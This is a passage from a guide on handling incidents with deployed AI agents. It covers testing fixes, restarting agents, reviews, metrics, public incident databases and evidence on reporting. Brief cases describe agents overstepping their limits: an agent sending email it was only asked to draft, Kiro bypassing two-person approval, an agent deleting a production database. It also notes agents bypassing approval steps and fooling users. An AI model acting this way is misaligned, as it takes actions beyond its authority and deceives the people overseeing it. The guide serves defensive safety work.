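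The runs also have to resemble the cases that caused trouble. If the old agent failed in only 1 of 500 ordinary orders, it would pass all 60 ordinary tests 89% of the time without any repair (0.998⁶⁰ ≈ 0.89). Testing items sold in packs, where the old agent often failed, is much more informative. If the team divides 60 runs equally among six variants, each variant gets only 10 runs, and the bound for any one variant is 26%.

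The rule covers only the kinds of situations tested. Sixty orders from one supplier without an error are little evidence that the fix works on another supplier's form. A fix that blocked one route in thousands of tests can still fail when agents look for new routes.

### When to restart the agent

OpenAI now decides separately for each type of work whether it can restart, and sets conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear lower-risk cyber tests to resume. It expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A smaller deployer can set simpler conditions for restarting.

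- The team has confirmed the cause, or has added a control that works whatever the cause was.
- Staff have replaced exposed credentials, cleaned the agent's memory and repaired the records it changed.
- The fix has passed the replays and variants, and the case file gives the number of runs and the resulting bound.
- The monitor has fired in a test, and the person on duty responded correctly.
- Someone who didn't build the fix has read the earlier alerts and approved the restart in writing.
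- The approval names the events that will stop the agent again, and who can stop it.

The team should restore the agent's permissions in stages. The purchasing agent might first prepare orders for a person to approve, then place small orders on its own, and later place larger ones, this time with a spending limit. The first stage also gives the team more test runs under real conditions, at little risk. If the team never finds the cause, it can keep the agent at that stage.

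## Learning from many incidents

When the purchasing agent is put back into use, the firm has fixed one fault in one agent. Its other agents may have tools with equally confusing fields, and the fault may return when the supplier updates the model. The firm therefore has to turn each finding into a lasting change and review many incidents together to see whether its changes work.

### From a review to a change

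CoSAI recommends holding a review with people from several teams within one or two weeks of resolving an incident. The review should also be blameless. If an employee approved an agent's bad action because her screen showed only "Send email?", the useful finding is that the screen showed too little. A review that concludes only that she should have checked usually leads to just a reminder to be careful.

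Here are two possible actions after the invoice agent emailed Harlow a reminder that an employee had asked it to draft.

| | An action that teaches nothing | A better action |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Remind staff to review the agent's outputs | Take away the agent's tool for sending mail, so that it can only save drafts |
| Owner | All staff | The person who manages the agent's permissions, by name |
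| Date | Ongoing | 20 November |
| Test | None | Ask for a draft many times in a test copy and confirm that no email leaves |
| Proof that it was done | A copy of the reminder | The permission list from the live system |
| Check that it worked | None | In February, search the mail server's log for messages from the agent |

The reminder would not have prevented this incident, because the agent sent the email before anyone could review it. The better action requires employees to send every reminder email themselves, and the incident review should record that someone accepted this extra work.

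Adding an approval step is a popular corrective action, but it can be weaker than it looks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes cases in which the agent bypassed the step, the step was missing for the one operation that mattered, or the agent inherited the approver's authority. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve production changes. A cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon had had at least one similar outage in the preceding months, but it tightened its review requirements only after this one.

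CoSAI also advises tracking each action until it is closed. Someone other than the action's owner should close it, after checking that the change is live and that the failure has stopped. A change can go live without stopping the failure. For example, the firm might remove the mail tool on time and find in February that the agent has been sending messages through the customer database instead.

The firm should also turn each confirmed failure into a permanent test, even if nobody has found the cause. It saves the request, documents and tool results that preceded the failure, and the outcome it wants, such as "no email sent". It then runs all its saved tests whenever the model, the instructions, a tool or a permission changes, and tries the relevant ones on its other agents. Each test needs several runs because, as when testing a single fix, one clean run proves little.

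### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of reports | Reports per thousand runs | Changes in reporting habits or in the agents' work |
| Time to detection | Median and longest time between an event and its detection | Old events that nobody has found yet |
| Repeat failures | Confirmed failures with a cause that an earlier action should have removed | A definition of "same cause" that is too loose or too narrow |
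| Share of reports that lead to a change | Closed reports with a verified change, divided by all closed reports | Trivial changes that staff make to meet a target |

Time to detection needs the most care. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. If the company had calculated its detection times at the end of August, it would have missed this incident, and detection would have looked faster than it was. Searching old traces has the opposite effect, because finding events that are months old raises the median even though the company has become better at detecting them.

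There is no correct share of reports that should lead to a change, since some are duplicates or turn out to be harmless. But a share near zero is a bad sign, and people who never hear of any result will probably stop reporting.

#### When more reports are good news

Suppose a firm's reports rise from 12 to 30 between two quarters, while its agents' runs rise from 40,000 to 150,000.

`12 / 40,000 × 1,000 = 0.30 reports per thousand runs`

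`30 / 150,000 × 1,000 = 0.20 reports per thousand runs`

The number of reports more than doubled, but the rate fell by a third. This drop is weak evidence of improvement, because if the rate had stayed the same, chance alone would put 12 or more of the 42 reports in the first 40,000 of the 190,000 runs about 16% of the time.

The kind of work may also have changed, as in this breakdown of the same figures.

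| Type of run | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Can change records or send messages | 10 reports in 10,000 runs (1.0 per thousand) | 24 reports in 20,000 runs (1.2 per thousand) |
| Can only read | 2 reports in 30,000 runs (0.07 per thousand) | 6 reports in 130,000 runs (0.05 per thousand) |
| All | 12 reports in 40,000 runs (0.30 per thousand) | 30 reports in 150,000 runs (0.20 per thousand) |

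Here the incident rate rose for runs that can do damage, and the overall rate fell only because most of the new runs were harmless lookups.

Reporting habits matter even more. If people reported 25% of failures in the first quarter and, after the firm added a report button, 50% in the second, there were 48 failures in the first quarter and 60 in the second, and the failure rate fell from 1.2 to 0.4 per thousand runs. If the share reported instead fell from 50% to 10%, there were 24 failures and then 300, and the rate rose from 0.6 to 2.0. The firm can't tell from the reports alone which of these happened, so it also needs to check randomly chosen runs regularly.

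Hospitals offer some evidence that a high reporting rate can be a good sign. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates also tended to have better staff survey results on safety culture. A manager who treats every rise in reports as a failure is likely to get fewer reports and learn less.

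Rates from different organisations are rarely comparable. timetobuildbob's blog post *170 Incidents Later*, written in an AI agent's name, reports 170 harm incidents in more than 4,000 sessions, or at most about 42 per thousand. The post is unusual in giving the number of sessions. But its count includes broken software builds and over-eager social media posts, found partly by nightly detectors, so a firm that counts only complaints would get a far lower figure from the same agent.

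### The shared collections

A single firm may see a particular failure only once, or not until it does serious damage, so there is a case for sharing information about incidents across firms. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes this sharing from formal reports to an authority and describes it as a continuous exchange in several directions, meant for learning and prevention.

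The main public collections differ in what they count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them with a new registry, and Wang and colleagues give the sizes of the two largest hand-curated collections. AIAAIC is an independent repository of incidents and controversies. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started its incident-sharing scheme in 2024.

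| Collection | Sources | What gets in | Size | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News articles and public submissions | Public cases in which a deployed AI system caused harm or controversy | 1,505 records (June 2026) | Says little about how an agent was set up |
| OECD's AI incidents monitor | News articles, which software groups by event | Incidents, and hazards that have caused no harm | Grows automatically; its totals mix incidents with hazards | AI writes the summaries and explains the labels |
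| AIAAIC | Public sources, selected by hand | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | 2,249 records (June 2026) | Covers much more than agents, and says little about their set-up |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Confidential submissions from organisations | Incidents involving AI systems, with a focus on security | Participants share the data privately | Outsiders cannot check or count the cases |
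| Agent Incident Registry | 17 types of source, including security advisories, court records and the press | Disclosed events, vulnerabilities and demonstrations that involve an agent | 487 records (September 2026) | A vendor runs it; few records show whether controls worked |

The OECD's common reporting framework, proposed in 2025, sets out what a report should contain, so that different countries' reports are easier to combine. Participants in NIST's May workshop also wanted common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to set up a community for exchanging lessons.

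The collections overlap, so adding their sizes together would count some incidents more than once. The PocketOS deletion, for example, appears in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. But when Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC entries and 16 AI Incident Database entries with "agent" in the title, they found only six events in both. A researcher who used one collection would have missed many of the events in the other.

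Totals also depend on whether reports, incidents or database entries are counted. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists one espionage campaign as a single incident with 34 reports. An entry in the OECD's monitor may not describe a particular event. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) is about a survey in which 32% of organisations had suffered breaches of their programming interfaces, and the monitor labels it a hazard. Other entries describe real incidents, such as OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which involved a 30-hour outage and lost reservations.

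Agents are also hard to find in the general collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository used an AI system to classify the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that system attributed around half of them to systems that generate video, voices or images. Wang and colleagues searched 3,754 records from the two hand-curated collections and found 695 incidents involving agents, which they define broadly enough to include companion chatbots. They then checked 280 of the records the search had excluded and found that 23 should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 230 agent incidents, or a quarter of all those in the records.

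#### A registry built for agents

Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates, merged 115 duplicates and kept 487 records. Each record has a permanent number and at least one fetched source, with a quotation to support the entry. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not fetch a source.

The registry's best feature is that it separates real harm from demonstrations. Only 184 of the 487 records (38%) involve harm to a real party. Such harm appears in 5 of the 285 records of responsibly disclosed vulnerabilities and research demonstrations, compared with 179 of the 202 records of attacks seen in the wild and failures without an attacker. The 38% therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind the registry contains, and is weak evidence of how dangerous agents are.

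This mix can produce a convincing but false pattern. In records where a generative AI system acted, 54% of the cases with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those with assistants. But most of the assistant cases were vulnerabilities and demonstrations, while more than half of the fully autonomous cases were attacks or failures in actual use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for these differences, the figures were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants. Even these adjusted figures rest on very few cases in some groups.

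Enkrypt AI, the vendor behind the registry, sells security products for agents, and Kumar and colleagues declare this conflict of interest. No correction process independent of their employer was running yet when they froze the dataset. One person made or settled the initial labels, and the second reviewer could see them, so nobody has measured how often two people would independently agree. The Agent Incident Registry (2026) requires people to ask before reusing the data, although it promises an open licence.

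#### What press-based records cannot show

An incident record based on press reports, without traces and settings, can make different failures look alike. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one with unexpected braking and the other with a misread stop sign. A database could easily file both under the same harm and technical cause, but the remedy for one would not necessarily prevent the other.

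According to Wang and colleagues, neither of the two hand-curated collections records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the harm. A deployer would need these facts to decide whether the same thing could happen in its own system.

Press coverage also favours severe events, consumer products and English-language stories. It seldom includes failures that a company catches internally or controls that worked. Hoefer expects a body of reports to show which safeguards catch which failures. That is plausible for detailed reports to an authority, but the existing public record is much less detailed. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information about how the controls performed.

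No collection of this kind can give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well. An increase in entries may mean more failures, more agents, more journalists or better software for finding articles.

Disclosures from developers fill some of the gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR chose 18 as the most interesting from its own evaluations and took 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's. Two companies supplied the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mostly reflect how much it publishes. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in the listed cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR cannot rule out far more severe cases that companies missed or did not disclose.

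Despite these limits, deployers can use the collections to write tests. Before launching a purchasing agent, a deployer can look up what has gone wrong with similar agents and try those cases in a test copy. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known set of agent security tests, involve an attacker. Their registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. A firm that relied on InjecAgent alone would not test for failures such as an agent deleting a database when no attacker is involved.

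Deployers can contribute cases too. CoSAI suggests submitting them to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, though the catalogue suits prompt injections better than ordinary mistakes. CoSAI also says companies often hold back because privacy rules would require them to anonymise the data first, which is a good reason to write an anonymised summary when closing each case.

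### Does reporting reduce harm?

The best-known argument for sharing reports comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots. A shared report might have saved the flight, and the accident helped persuade the American authorities to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

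However, one case cannot show how many accidents reporting prevents. Flying became much safer in the following decades, but airlines also gained ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance systems, better simulators and new crew training. No similar group of airlines had all of these without a reporting system. The reports cannot be used to answer this either because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA states that they cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur or to establish a stable trend.

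*How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of incident reporting in health care. It found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change their procedures, but little evidence that patients' outcomes improved. It also found no strong evidence that reporting systems worked better than other ways of detecting errors.

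Hutchinson and colleagues found no apparent association between hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates. This is a weak test of whether reporting makes hospitals safer. Most hospital deaths have nothing to do with errors, so a real benefit could be too small to detect. Hospitals that report more may also differ in other ways.

*Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care* (Landrigan and colleagues, 2010) also reports a null result, using a better measure of harm. Reviewers read randomly chosen patient records from ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state with an unusually strong commitment to patient safety. They found about 25 harms per 100 admissions and no significant fall between 2002 and 2007. The study shows that years of effort can leave the total amount of harm much the same, but it cannot show that reporting failed because it did not isolate reporting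 from the hospitals' other safety work.

Taken together, the health care studies suggest that collecting reports achieves little if nobody acts on them, though few of the studies tested this directly.

No one appears to have measured how reporting affects the harm AI agents cause. None of the work on the collections above tests whether organisations that report or share incidents have fewer of them afterwards. Kumar and colleagues say that their registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. The laws and guidance that call for more reporting therefore rest on analogy with other industries and on individual cases.

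A large deployer with many teams running agents could test the full process of reports, reviews and tracked actions by introducing it in half of those teams, chosen at random, six months before the rest. Reviewers who do not know which teams are in which half would then check random traces from both. They should not compare the number of reports, since the process itself would increase reporting.

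If 1% of runs contained a failure and the process cut that to 0.5%, reviewers would need to read about 4,700 traces from each half of the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At five minutes a trace, that is nearly 800 hours of work. The test would in practice need more traces than this, because runs by the same team tend to fail in similar ways. A small firm could not do this alone, but a major developer or a trade body could.
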